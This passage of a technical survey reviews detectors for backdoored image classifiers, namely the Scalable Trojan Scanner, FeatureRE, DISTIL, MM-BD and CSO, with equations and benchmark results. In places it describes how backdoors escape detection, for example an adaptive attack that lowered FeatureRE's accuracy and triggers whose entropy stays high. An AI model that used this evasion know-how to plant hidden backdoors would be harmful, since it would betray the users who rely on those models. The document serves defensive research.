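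The argument has a gap because the lemma holds for any trigger that sends nearly all images to one class, including a warp, while STS can only search for patches. A low bound on the entropy of warped images does not help a defender who cannot recover the warp.

### Several effective triggers in one model

Harikumar and colleagues also trained ten traffic-sign models with 2 × 2 triggers and ran the search 50 times on each, starting from different random patches. The recovered patches differed, and only some looked like the original trigger, but all were equally effective. K-means clustering usually sorted each model's patches into four to six groups. The researchers suggest that the network has to learn something common to real stop signs and pictures with the trigger, and so comes to accept a range of inputs between the two.

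For each model, they compared the original trigger with the closest of the 50 recovered patches. The typical difference per colour value averaged 0.17 across the ten models, on a scale from 0 to 1. They call these patches almost identical to the originals, which seems too strong because the closest of 50 patches with random colours would typically differ by about 0.25.

The paper presents this analysis as the first of its kind, but Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) had already reported something similar in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*. They repeated trigger inversion from different random starts on a CIFAR-10 model with a 3 × 3 trigger. The recovered triggers formed a continuous set, and many had a higher success rate than the attacker's trigger. The two findings may describe the same thing, because k-means divides any set of points into clusters, even a continuous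 one.

Other researchers have since found alternative triggers in different ways. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, built several effective triggers for a poisoned classifier without knowing the original. They used a program to alter images to fool a smoothed version of the classifier, and a person then made triggers from colours or cropped pieces of those images. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers. They found such triggers for four attacks on two larger architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, although they computed a separate change for each image instead of one patch for all images.

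This makes detection easier, because the defender only has to find one effective trigger, and it need not resemble the attacker's. But it makes the backdoor harder to remove. When Qiao and colleagues retrained models to ignore a single recovered trigger, the attacker's trigger still worked on 2.4% to 51.4% of images. Retraining on the whole range of recovered triggers reduced this to between 1.2% and 5.9%.

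### Universal adversarial patches and false alarms

The lemma bounds the scores of backdoored models but not of clean ones. Low entropy is evidence of a backdoor only if clean models score high, which has to be shown by experiment. In the 2020 tests, the search never found a patch that made a clean network's predictions agree across images. Harikumar and colleagues concluded that clean models have no such patch.

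Three years earlier, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, had made one for ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They placed a patch on many images at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the class "toaster". In one test, the network VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. Patches trained on four networks also worked on a fifth, though they had to be larger to be reliable.

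A patch like this, which works on any image and needs no backdoor, is called a universal adversarial patch. It makes the prediction vectors more alike, just as a planted trigger does. If the STS search finds one in a clean model, the entropy will be low and STS will flag the model.

A size limit might exclude some universal patches, since they are often larger than planted triggers, but it would not exclude all of them. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that made a clean VGG16 assign 93.82% of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to one class. The largest triggers in the STS experiment covered 6% of the picture, so a limit loose enough to admit them would also admit this patch.

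With that success rate and 1,000 classes, the entropy must lie between 0.33 and 0.95 bits. If the defender assumes an attack success rate of 99%, the STS threshold is 0.18 bits, and the clean VGG16 would pass with this patch. If they assume 90%, the threshold rises to 1.47 bits, and STS would wrongly flag the model as backdoored.

Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 normally trained models they took from the internet, 315 in total. Most of the models were image classifiers. The count includes warps, filters and other changes that STS would not find, as well as changes that affect only one source class. Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data, but also to the architecture and training procedure. Reese and colleagues suggest that a detector's false positive rate may depend on how common such weaknesses are.

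The clearest evidence comes from *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (Harikumar, Rana and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by four of the six researchers who designed STS. They ran STS on a larger modern network, a Pre-activation ResNet-18. Trained on clean CIFAR-10 data, this network classified 94.6% of images correctly, compared with 67.1% for the small network in the 2020 tests. STS correctly flagged a backdoored version, but it also flagged a clean one. The researchers concluded that a large and complex network can have such a patch even when it is clean. They tested only one clean network, so the false positive rate is unknown, but this result on a new architecture contradicts their earlier conclusion.

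The problem arises because the score leaves out patch size, the evidence Neural Cleanse relies on. In STS, size matters only through the maximum patch size and the weight $\lambda$ of the opacity penalty. If these are too strict, the search can miss a large trigger, and if they are too loose, it can find a universal patch in a clean model. The lemma provides a threshold but no method for choosing these settings.

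In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) describe a related detector for encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. An encoder has no classes to loop over, so they too search for one patch that makes the outputs for all images alike. But they require a fixed level of similarity and use the size of the smallest patch that achieves it as the score, because clean encoders need much larger patches than backdoored ones. They tested 444 encoders and report high accuracy, though only for fixed triggers that affect all classes.

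*Pick your Poison* proposes another remedy, in which the defender retrains the model to remove any backdoor, then looks for a trigger that works on the original model but not on the repaired copy. A universal patch should work on both. The method depends on a thorough repair, which the 2026 results make doubtful. Abad and colleagues applied a repair method called BAN to backdoored CIFAR-10 models, and the attacker's trigger then worked on only 8% to 21% of images. Their alternative triggers, tailored to each image, still worked on 74% to 87%.

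### Backdoors that leave the entropy high

STS can also miss backdoors completely, because the score assumes that the trigger sends almost every image to one class. Suppose a ten-class model has a one-to-one backdoor that turns cats into dogs, and the defender has equal numbers of images from each class. With the trigger on all of them, a perfect classifier would predict no cats, 20% dogs and 10% for each of the other eight classes. The entropy is

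$$H = 8 \times 0.1 \times \log_2 10 + 0.2 \times \log_2 5 \approx 3.12$$

This is only 0.2 bits below the maximum, and it is well inside the range of the clean CIFAR-10 models, 2.55 to 3.32. More generally, if a trigger moves $k$ of $C$ balanced classes to one target class, the entropy is

$$H = \log_2 C - \frac{k+1}{C}\log_2(k+1)$$

For ten classes this gives:

| Source classes moved to the target | Entropy (bits) |
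|---|---|
| 1 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 0.47 |
| 9 (all-to-one) | 0 |

STS would flag only the all-to-one backdoor with the threshold of 0.1125, and would also flag the one with eight source classes with the threshold of 0.79. An all-to-all backdoor leaves the images evenly spread across the classes, so the entropy stays at its maximum of 3.32. These figures assume the defender already has the attacker's exact trigger, so a better search for the trigger would not solve the problem.

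STS can handle an attacker who plants separate triggers for many target classes, provided each trigger works on all images. Unlike the outlier test in Neural Cleanse, STS only needs to find one of the triggers. In the 2022 test, the backdoored ResNet had seven target classes out of ten, and STS identified one of them.

### The 2022 successor

Harikumar and colleagues kept the entropy score in their 2022 detector, Multi-Target Defense, but changed the search. The detector looks for a change to a single image that makes the classifier assign that image to a given target class. The change must stay within a region covering at most a quarter of the image. The detector then pastes the same change onto a separate set of images and calculates the entropy of the classifier's predictions.

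In a clean model, a change found for one image should usually fail on others. In a backdoored model, some changes will exploit the backdoor and work on nearly all images. The detector flags a class if any change found for it scores below the lemma's threshold, now calculated with an assumed success rate of 90%. The detector must again loop over classes, a step STS had removed, and run nine searches for each starting image in a ten-class model.

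The researchers tested the detector on handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and faces, using ResNets for all but the digits. It classified every model correctly, but each dataset had only one clean and two backdoored models, so the evidence on false alarms comes from just four clean models. All the backdoored models had patch triggers and several target classes.

Identifying the target classes was harder. The F1 score was 1.0 on CIFAR-10 but below 0.5 on the faces, because a trigger for one person also affected people who looked similar. The results also depended on the assumed success rate. Lowering it from 99% to 90% raised the F1 score from 0.28 to 0.81 for the smaller trigger on the traffic signs, but reduced the score from 0.92 to 0.82 on the digits. In a CIFAR-10 test without the limit on the search region, the detector missed the backdoor.

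The new detector still cannot find a trigger that affects only a small part of the images, and Harikumar and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that works only on black cats. They also set aside input-dependent triggers, which they consider a minor threat because a camera sees an object from several angles and the trigger would have to change each time. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (2022), from the same institute at Deakin University, addresses such triggers by filtering each picture before it reaches the classifier. This can protect a system in use, but the defender does not learn whether the model has a backdoor.

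## FeatureRE and DISTIL: recovering triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse and the Scalable Trojan Scanner both search for a patch, so neither can directly recover a warp, a colour filter or a pattern that changes from picture to picture. FeatureRE (2022) instead looks for a consistent change in the network's internal features, and DISTIL (2025) uses an image generator to produce candidate triggers.

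### Why a pixel mask misses other triggers

A mask-based search mixes each pixel with a fixed colour. Suppose an attacker's filter mixes every pixel with 20% orange. A mask with an opacity of 0.2 everywhere can reproduce this filter, but on a 32 × 32 picture its size is about 205, compared with 9 for a 3 × 3 patch. The size penalty steers the search away from such a mask, and a detector that scores masks by size would classify it as normal.

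Other triggers don't fit the formula. When a filter turns a picture black and white, the new value of each pixel depends on all three of its old colour values. In a warp, each new value comes from a nearby pixel, whose value differs from picture to picture. An input-dependent trigger has no single pattern to find.

A mask search can still catch some of these models, because changes other than the attacker's trigger often activate a backdoor. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, ran Neural Cleanse on 60 models with warp backdoors and 60 with input-dependent ones. It flagged 34 of the warp models and none of the input-dependent ones. Abad and colleagues found alternative triggers for both kinds of backdoor, with each trigger tailored to a single picture.

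### The pattern in the features

*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei et al., 2022) introduced FeatureRE, which splits the classifier into two parts. The first, $f_1$, runs from the input to the last convolutional layer and turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $a = f_1(x)$. The second, $f_2$, turns those features into class scores.

If a trigger works whatever the picture shows, some of the features should take similar values whenever the trigger is present, and those values should lead to the target class whatever the other features are. With a mask $m$ that selects the features and a list $t$ of their values, triggered pictures should lie near the set

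$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

Wang, Mei and colleagues call the set $H$ a hyperplane, although a hyperplane strictly fixes only one linear combination of the features and $H$ fixes every selected feature. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 images, the last convolutional layer produces 8,192 numbers. A mask covering 5% of them fixes about 410 and leaves the rest free.

As evidence, the researchers plotted the features of ResNet-18 networks with six kinds of backdoor. They picked the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor and measured how active these were. Most triggered pictures gave similar values, while clean pictures did not. The plots partly reflect the choice of neurons, since neurons selected for their role in the backdoor tend to separate triggered pictures from clean ones.

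### How FeatureRE searches

A search over features alone has no natural limits. Pixel values have a fixed range, but feature values do not, and many combinations of them may not correspond to any picture. FeatureRE therefore also searches for a transformation $G$ of the picture that produces the feature pattern. $G$ is a small image-to-image neural network, so it can represent a warp or a filter as well as a patch. For a target class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean images, the problem is

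$$\min_{G,m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_2((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\, y_t\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot f_1(G(X))\big)$$

subject to three limits:

$$\lVert G(X)-X\rVert \le \tau_1, \qquad \operatorname{std}\big(m\odot f_1(G(X))\big) \le \tau_2, \qquad \lVert m\rVert \le \tau_3$$

The first limit keeps the altered pictures close to the originals. The second requires the selected features to have nearly the same values in every altered picture, a looser form of the hyperplane condition. The third restricts the mask to 5% of the features.

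The program takes a batch of clean pictures, adjusts $G$, then adjusts $m$, and repeats this up to 400 times for each candidate. It then pastes the values $t$ into the features of clean pictures and flags the model if the classifier assigns more than 80% of them to the target class. This test measures how $f_2$ responds to the feature pattern, not whether $G$ works as a trigger, because it does not run the pictures altered by $G$ through the whole network.

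The tested version added K-Arm's method for concentrating on promising classes and a separate check to set aside universal adversarial patterns. Such patterns caused a false alarm for the Scalable Trojan Scanner.

### Original results and a later test

Wang, Mei and colleagues gave the detector ten clean pictures per class. With fewer, accuracy fell sharply. Their main comparison used ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each trigger:

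| Trigger | K-Arm accuracy | FeatureRE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 50% | 93% |
| Warp | 73% | 93% |
| Input-dependent | 55% | 95% |

K-Arm missed all 20 models backdoored with colour filters, so its 50% accuracy came entirely from classifying clean models correctly. FeatureRE also reached 90% accuracy on handwritten-digit and traffic-sign models with warping triggers, and it judged nine of ten models correctly on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with sample-specific triggers.

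A broader test combined seven attacks with five convolutional architectures. Accuracy was between 80% and 100% in all 35 combinations. Average accuracy across the architectures was highest for patches (97%) and lowest (about 85%) for all-to-all backdoors and for an attack that leaves every training label correct.

In 2024 Xu and colleagues tested FeatureRE again as a baseline for their own detector. They used CIFAR-10 and trained 20 models for each combination of trigger and architecture. FeatureRE flagged these shares:

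| Models | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| Patch | 70% | 65% | 95% |
| Blended pattern | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Warp | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| Input-dependent | 75% | 40% | 70% |
| Fewer colour levels | 60% | 25% | 80% |

FeatureRE's average accuracy was 72.5%, well below the original 93%. The results also varied with the architecture in a way that trigger type doesn't explain. FeatureRE detected every warping trigger in DenseNet-121 but only 60% in VGG16, while it detected blended patterns more often in VGG16 than in DenseNet-121.

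### What FeatureRE needs from the network

FeatureRE needs a layer in which the backdoor's features are separate from the others. In the original tests on ResNet-18, its detection accuracy was 86.5% when the researchers split the network at the ninth convolutional layer and 94.75% when they split it at the last. They argue that a successful backdoor must produce this separation by the last convolutional layer, because otherwise either the attack or the model's accuracy on clean images would suffer.

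Their own adaptive attack, designed to evade FeatureRE, supports this only partly. They trained patch backdoors with an extra penalty that discouraged the separation, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 94.3% to 87.4%, but the backdoor still worked on most pictures, with the attack success rate falling from nearly 100% to 93.7%.

Xu and colleagues suggest that feature-space detectors rely on very prominent backdoor features, and that a simple patch produces weaker features than a warp. But *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that patches and blended patterns left large traces in feature space, while warps and other faint triggers gave mixed results. A backdoor can be conspicuous by one group's measure and weak by the other's, because Tajalli and colleagues measured how far triggered pictures lie from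 clean ones, whereas Xu and colleagues measured how strongly the features picked out by a mask mislead the classifier.

Tajalli and colleagues also found that architecture matters. They ranked eight attacks by the size of their feature-space traces. The rankings for ResNet-18 and VGG16 agreed fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. Between ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, the correlation was only 0.35, partly because some attacks worked poorly on the transformer. FeatureRE's published tests cover only convolutional networks, so they don't show whether a transformer has an equally suitable layer.

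*UNICORN* (2023) searches for a transformation of the image into another space where the trigger becomes a simple mask and pattern, so one program can cover patches, filters, warps and reduced colour levels. In the 2024 comparison, its accuracy was 78.6%, higher than FeatureRE's, but it flagged 20 of 60 clean models, compared with ten for FeatureRE and none for Neural Cleanse. A more flexible search can fit more kinds of trigger, but it also has more ways to find a trigger in a clean model.

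BAN avoided this problem in the same tests. It makes small changes to the network's weights that maximise errors on clean pictures. In a backdoored model, these errors tend to fall in the target class, and BAN then uses a feature mask to strengthen this tendency. Xu and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 97.2% and no false alarms among the 60 clean models.

### Why a pixel search finds adversarial noise

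*DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) starts from another weakness of trigger inversion. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and a search over all of them can usually find a slight change that alters the classifier's answer. Such changes, called adversarial perturbations, often look like noise. Like universal adversarial patches, they also exist for clean models.

The problem can be worse if the attacker used adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed pictures so that it learns to resist them. A clean model without this training may then be easier to fool than the backdoored one, which reverses the order of the scores.

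DISTIL generates the pattern with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. The model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step until a picture remains. Because it has learned from real pictures, it tends to produce coherent shapes and colours, which restricts the search to a much smaller set of patterns. DISTIL uses GLIDE, a generator from OpenAI trained on about 64 million images, and runs it for 50 steps.

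### Steering the generator

For each pair of a source class $s$ and a target class $y$, DISTIL changes the generator's steps so that the emerging picture looks more like $y$ and less like $s$ to the classifier under inspection. Let $x_t$ be the noisy picture at step $t$, with $t$ counting down to zero. The generator normally draws the next picture from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$. DISTIL changes the mean to

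$$\tilde{\mu}_t = \mu_t + \Sigma_t \nabla_{x_t}\log\frac{p(y\mid x_t)}{p(s\mid x_t)} + \eta_t$$

where $p$ stands for the classifier's probabilities. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, so the logarithm of their ratio is just the difference between the two logits, $z_y - z_s$. Each step therefore pushes the picture towards a higher target logit and a lower source logit, and the logits of other classes have no effect.

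The last term, $\eta_t$, is random noise that shrinks as the steps proceed. Adversarial perturbations are often fragile, so this noise should disrupt them while leaving sturdier patterns intact. DISTIL accepts the final image as a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high confidence, such as 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

The search needs no clean images because the classifier responds to pictures from the generator instead of real examples. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) had already described a search that could start from a noise image, but that search worked on pixels and looked for unusually high activity inside the network.

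### From pattern to score

DISTIL adds the candidate trigger $\delta$ to held-out pictures of the source class and measures

$$S(s,y) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\big[p(y\mid x+\delta) - p(s\mid x+\delta)\big]$$

The model's score is the highest value over all pairs of classes and can range from −1 to 1. If the pattern makes the classifier give pictures of cats an average probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "cat", the score for that pair is 0.85. If the averages are instead 0.10 for "dog" and 0.70 for "cat", the score is −0.60. Mirzaei and colleagues expect a planted trigger to work on new pictures much better than any pattern found in a clean model.

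This step needs clean images, so only the search is "data-free". A defender without any images could generate candidate triggers but couldn't calculate the score as defined.

Searching every pair of source and target classes is slow for a model with 130 classes, because there are 16,770 pairs. A faster version tries only one source class for each target, the one whose average features differ most from the target's. In the TrojAI round with up to 130 classes, this cut the average time from 14.4 hours to 0.2 hours. The faster version suits all-to-one backdoors, but with a one-to-one backdoor it may never try the attacker's source class.

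### Results on BackdoorBench and TrojAI

Mirzaei and colleagues used two public collections of models. From BackdoorBench they took models with 11 kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and TinyImageNet, and added 100 clean models because the collection had only one per architecture. They compared DISTIL with 11 other detectors, including Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, UMD and UNICORN, but not FeatureRE. The strongest on average was BTI-DBF, which tries to separate a network's normal features from its backdoor features and then trains a trigger generator. Average accuracy over the three datasets was as follows for six of the triggers:

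| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | BTI-DBF | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 76.2% | 82.8% | 92.8% |
| Blended pattern | 60.7% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Sinusoidal signal | 52.9% | 79.7% | 91.0% |
| Warp | 57.8% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| Input-dependent | 56.1% | 78.7% | 91.6% |
| Sample-specific | 61.6% | 72.4% | 86.6% |

DISTIL averaged 88.5% accuracy over all 11 attacks, about seven percentage points more than BTI-DBF, though another detector beat it in eight of the 33 attack-dataset combinations. DISTIL did nearly as well on all-to-all backdoors, with accuracy between 81.3% and 90.8%. This is consistent with its pair-by-pair search.

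The architectures included a vision transformer, which FeatureRE's tests lacked. *DISTIL* reports 88.5% for a pre-activation ResNet-18, 89.3% for VGG-19, 92.8% for the transformer and 87.6% for ConvNeXt Tiny, a newer convolutional network. These similar results suggest that the method does not depend on one design.

The results on TrojAI, whose models come in rounds of generally increasing difficulty, were less one-sided:

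| TrojAI round | Main features | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Artificial traffic signs, five classes | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| 1 | Polygon patches, all-to-one | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| 2 | Colour filters added, 23 architectures | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | Adversarial training added | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| 4 | One-to-one, with conditions on when triggers work | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 11 | Up to 130 classes and four triggers | 61.7% | 80.4% |

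DISTIL's average accuracy of about 81% is only slightly above K-Arm's 80%, and the lead comes from round 11. K-Arm averaged 83.8% over the first five rounds, compared with 81.7% for DISTIL. DISTIL's advantage is that its accuracy changed little as the triggers and label mappings became more complicated.

The DISTIL paper labels these TrojAI figures as accuracy in one table and ROC-AUC in another. The best trigger-inversion teams in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* had ROC-AUCs of 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.86 on rounds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11. If DISTIL's figures are also ROC-AUC, those teams did better on all five rounds.

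### Which parts of DISTIL matter

Mirzaei and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method and tested each version on the six TrojAI rounds:

| Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Search pixels instead of using a diffusion model | −10.0 to −26.5 |
| Add no noise during the search | −1.2 to −4.0 |
| Use fixed settings instead of tuned ones | −2.5 to −7.1 |
| Try one source class per target | −2.3 to −5.6 |
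| Use a generator trained on ImageNet | −0.2 to −3.6 |
| Use a generator trained on LSUN, a set of mainly scene photographs | −3.3 to −8.7 |
| Let clean pictures guide the search | +0.7 to +3.5 |

The pixel search used clean images, so its row compares it with the version of DISTIL that also used them. The diffusion model contributes most, especially in the later rounds. The choice of generator also matters, and the faster version is less accurate, although the paper says it keeps the same accuracy.

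### What DISTIL still assumes

DISTIL adds one fixed pattern to every picture, so it cannot exactly reproduce a warp or an input-dependent trigger. It detects such backdoors only if they can also be activated by a pattern that the generator can produce. The BackdoorBench results suggest that they often can, though warps were among the harder cases. An attacker could try to build a backdoor that such substitute patterns don't activate, and these tests did not include an attack designed against DISTIL.

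The search can also find ordinary features of a class instead of a trigger. A generator steered from "cat" towards "horse" might produce a picture of a horse, and adding that picture to photographs of cats could make even a clean model classify them as horses. In the examples Mirzaei and colleagues show from clean TrojAI models, the patterns look like shapeless noise, but the formula does not rule out a recognisable object. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes a related risk for inversion in general. When an attacker hides the trigger among features of the source class, an imprecise search may recover those features instead.

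DISTIL can correctly flag a model as backdoored but misidentify the target class. In its own results on the traffic signs, it distinguished clean from backdoored models with an average accuracy of 88.7%, but identified the target class in only about 72% of backdoored models.

Some evidence suggests that both methods give informative scores across different triggers and architectures, and the evidence for DISTIL covers a wider range. Neither has been shown to work everywhere with one fixed threshold. FeatureRE's 80% threshold did well in its original tests, but the 2024 results varied widely between architectures. DISTIL's settings were tuned on TrojAI training models, and Mirzaei and colleagues report overall accuracy but not false positive rates for each architecture.

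DISTIL's fixed threshold also has the same multiple-comparisons problem as Neural Cleanse. DISTIL's score is the maximum over all pairs of classes, but unlike UMD, it doesn't raise its threshold as the number of pairs grows.

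## MM-BD and TRODO: looking for inputs on which a model is unusually confident

FeatureRE and DISTIL can recover more kinds of trigger than a patch search, but both still rely on assumptions about the trigger's form. MM-BD and TRODO skip recovering the trigger and look for side effects of backdoor training on a model's confidence. These effects should appear whatever the trigger looks like. MM-BD measures how far any picture can raise one class's score above the others. TRODO measures how easily small changes make a model confident about pictures that belong to none of its classes.

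### The maximum margin of a class

The margin of a class on a given picture is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If a picture gets 9 for "dog", 4 for "cat" and less for everything else, the margin of "dog" is 5. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, search for the largest margin that each class $c$ can reach:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[g_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} g_k(x)\Big]$$

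Here $g_c(x)$ is the logit of class $c$, and $x$ can be any image with valid pixel values. For each class, the program starts from 30 random noise images, adjusts the pixels of each until the margin stops growing, and keeps the largest margin. The search uses no mask, size limit, source class or clean images.

The method uses logits because the differences in margin it looks for nearly disappear after softmax. In a ten-class model, a margin of 10 already gives the leading class a probability above 99.9%, so margins of 20 and 40 would both give probabilities of almost 1.

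The paper first appeared in 2022 as *Universal Post-Training Backdoor Detection*, and the published version came out at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

### Why a trigger should enlarge the margin

The ordinary features of a class vary a lot. Photographs of birds, for example, differ in species, angle and lighting. A trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, and it has to outweigh the features of the image's real class. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network therefore overfits to the trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers all the others. They saw both effects in a model with a backdoor whose target class was "deer". When they searched for an image that maximized the "deer" logit, the other logits were much lower than in a clean model.

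A linear classifier gives a simple version of the argument. Let $w_c$ be the weights of class $c$, so that $g_c(x) = w_c \cdot x$, and suppose the classifier gets every training image right by a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean image $x_s$ from the source class $s$, and for the same image with a trigger $v$ added and the label changed to $t$, this means

$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x_s \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot(x_s + v) \ge \tau$$

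Adding the two gives

$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$$

So the trigger alone contributes at least $2\tau$ to the target's margin over the source class, twice the margin guaranteed for a training image. If the attacker poisoned images from every other class, the same bound applies to the target's margin over each of them.

This result motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. It covers only linear models and triggers that the attacker adds to the image. It also compares only lower bounds, so a clean class could still reach a margin well above $2\tau$ on some unusual image.

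### From margins to a p-value

MM-BD applies the Gamma test from the pairwise detector of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis to the margins, but sets aside only the largest one, $r_{\max}$. If $H_0$ is the fitted probability of a margin up to a given size, then for $K$ classes

$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^{K-1}$$

The detector flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05 and names the class with the largest margin as the target.

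Suppose a ten-class model has a largest margin of 34, and the other nine are 20, 21, 22 and so on up to 28. A Gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as those nine gives a single class a probability of about 0.00026 of exceeding 34. Allowing for nine comparisons, $p$ is about 0.002. Two small changes to these invented numbers reverse the verdict:

| Largest margin | Other nine margins | $p$ | Verdict |
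|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 20 to 28 | 0.002 | flagged |
| 30 | 20 to 28 | 0.12 | passes |
| 34 | 20 to 27, and 33 | 0.08 | passes |

The backdoor is weaker in the second row. It is as strong in the third row as in the first, but one clean class also has a large margin, which widens the fitted curve enough to hide the target class.

### Results on four datasets

Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested five triggers on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks. Each table cell gives the result for backdoors with one source class, followed by the result for all-to-one backdoors. A detection counts only if the method also identifies the correct target class.

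| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Pairwise detector | MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard over the whole picture | 67% / 100% | 100% / 97% | 87% / 90% |
| One brightened pixel | 57% / 37% | 93% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| Noise patch | 93% / 97% | 23% / 13% | 90% / 100% |
| Single-colour patch | 90% / 77% | 17% / 23% | 77% / 100% |
| Blended noise patch | 37% / 33% | 47% / 63% | 87% / 100% |
| False alarms on clean models | 43% | 23% | 13% |

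Each of the two older methods did well on the kind of trigger it assumes and badly on some others, while MM-BD never fell below 77%. MM-BD also took about 27 seconds per model, compared with more than 300 for each of the others. The paper gives the sample size as ten models per attack in one place and 30 in another.

MM-BD also caught all ten models with warp backdoors and eight of ten with input-dependent ones. Results on the other datasets were similar except for the chessboard, which MM-BD found in only six of ten CIFAR-100 models and seven of ten traffic-sign models. Each dataset had its own architecture, so the tests don't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

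Against an attack that leaves every training label correct, MM-BD detected more models when the backdoor worked better. It detected all ten models when the attack success rate was 94%, six of ten at 65%, and one of ten at 11%, where the backdoor barely worked.

### Large margins in clean models

A threshold of 0.05 should produce 5% false alarms, but the rate on CIFAR-10 was 11% to 13%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues point out that a ten-class model provides only nine margins for fitting the curve. Excluding the largest margin also tends to make the curve too narrow when the model is clean. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 eliminated the false alarms but reduced the detection rate from 91% to 82%.

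Uneven training data can also cause false alarms. The researchers trained clean networks on 1,000 images of each CIFAR-10 class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD tolerated a moderate excess of trucks but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. They also trained a clean network with an extra reward for a large margin in one class. It classified 91.4% of images correctly, and its $p$ was about $10^{-11}$, smaller than many backdoored models would produce. Honest developers have no reason to train a network this way, but the example shows that a large margin can occur without a trigger.

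MM-BD's outlier test, like the one in Neural Cleanse, fails on all-to-all backdoors because they leave no normal classes for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the margins of all-to-all targets were still clearly larger than those of classes in ten clean networks, but a defender can make this comparison only with clean models of the same kind, which MM-BD was meant to do without. An attacker who knows the method and controls the training can also keep the target's margin small.

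### Removing a class's ordinary features

Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO) addresses the problem shown in the third row of the worked example. CSO is the penalty on a class's ordinary features described earlier as an addition to Neural Cleanse. In MM-BD, it should shrink most margins, while the target class keeps the part of its margin that comes from the trigger.

To calculate the penalty, Yang and colleagues split the network after its last convolutional layer, so that $S(x)$ is the list of features for a picture $x$. For each class $t$ they use clean images of that class to learn a mask $v_t$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The rest of the network should recognise the class from the features the mask keeps and fail to recognise it from the others. The search for a large margin then pays a penalty for resembling those features:

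$$C_t(z) = \operatorname{mean}_{x}\,\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S(z),\, v_t\odot S(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $z$ is the image being optimised, $x$ runs over the clean images of class $t$, and the cosine is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal. MM-BD with CSO maximises the margin minus $\lambda C_t(z)$. The score and the test across classes are unchanged, so the score is still the margin.

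Yang and colleagues made their test hard by using about the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate, usually around 90%. They trained ten models per attack and ran each detector five times on every model. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Models | Share of training images mislabelled | MM-BD | MM-BD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly passed | 0 | 86% | 96% |
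| Patch, all-to-one | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| Warp, all-to-one | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| Fewer colour levels, all-to-one | 1% | 0% | 36% |
| Patch, one-to-one | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Chessboard, one-to-one | 0.2% | 32% | 78% |
| Warp, one-to-one | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| Input-dependent, one-to-one | 3% | 10% | 48% |

CSO helped in most cases, often by a lot, though not with the all-to-one warp. The table also weakens the claim that MM-BD works for any number of source classes. In the original tests, MM-BD detected 87% of one-to-one chessboard backdoors in models each trained with 2,000 poisoned images. With about 100 poisoned images, the same trigger in the same architecture still worked on more than 90% of images, but MM-BD detected only 32% of the backdoors. Raising the poisoning rate to 10% increased detection of the all-to-one backdoor that reduces colour levels, from 0% to 66% for MM-BD and from 36%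 to 88% for CSO.

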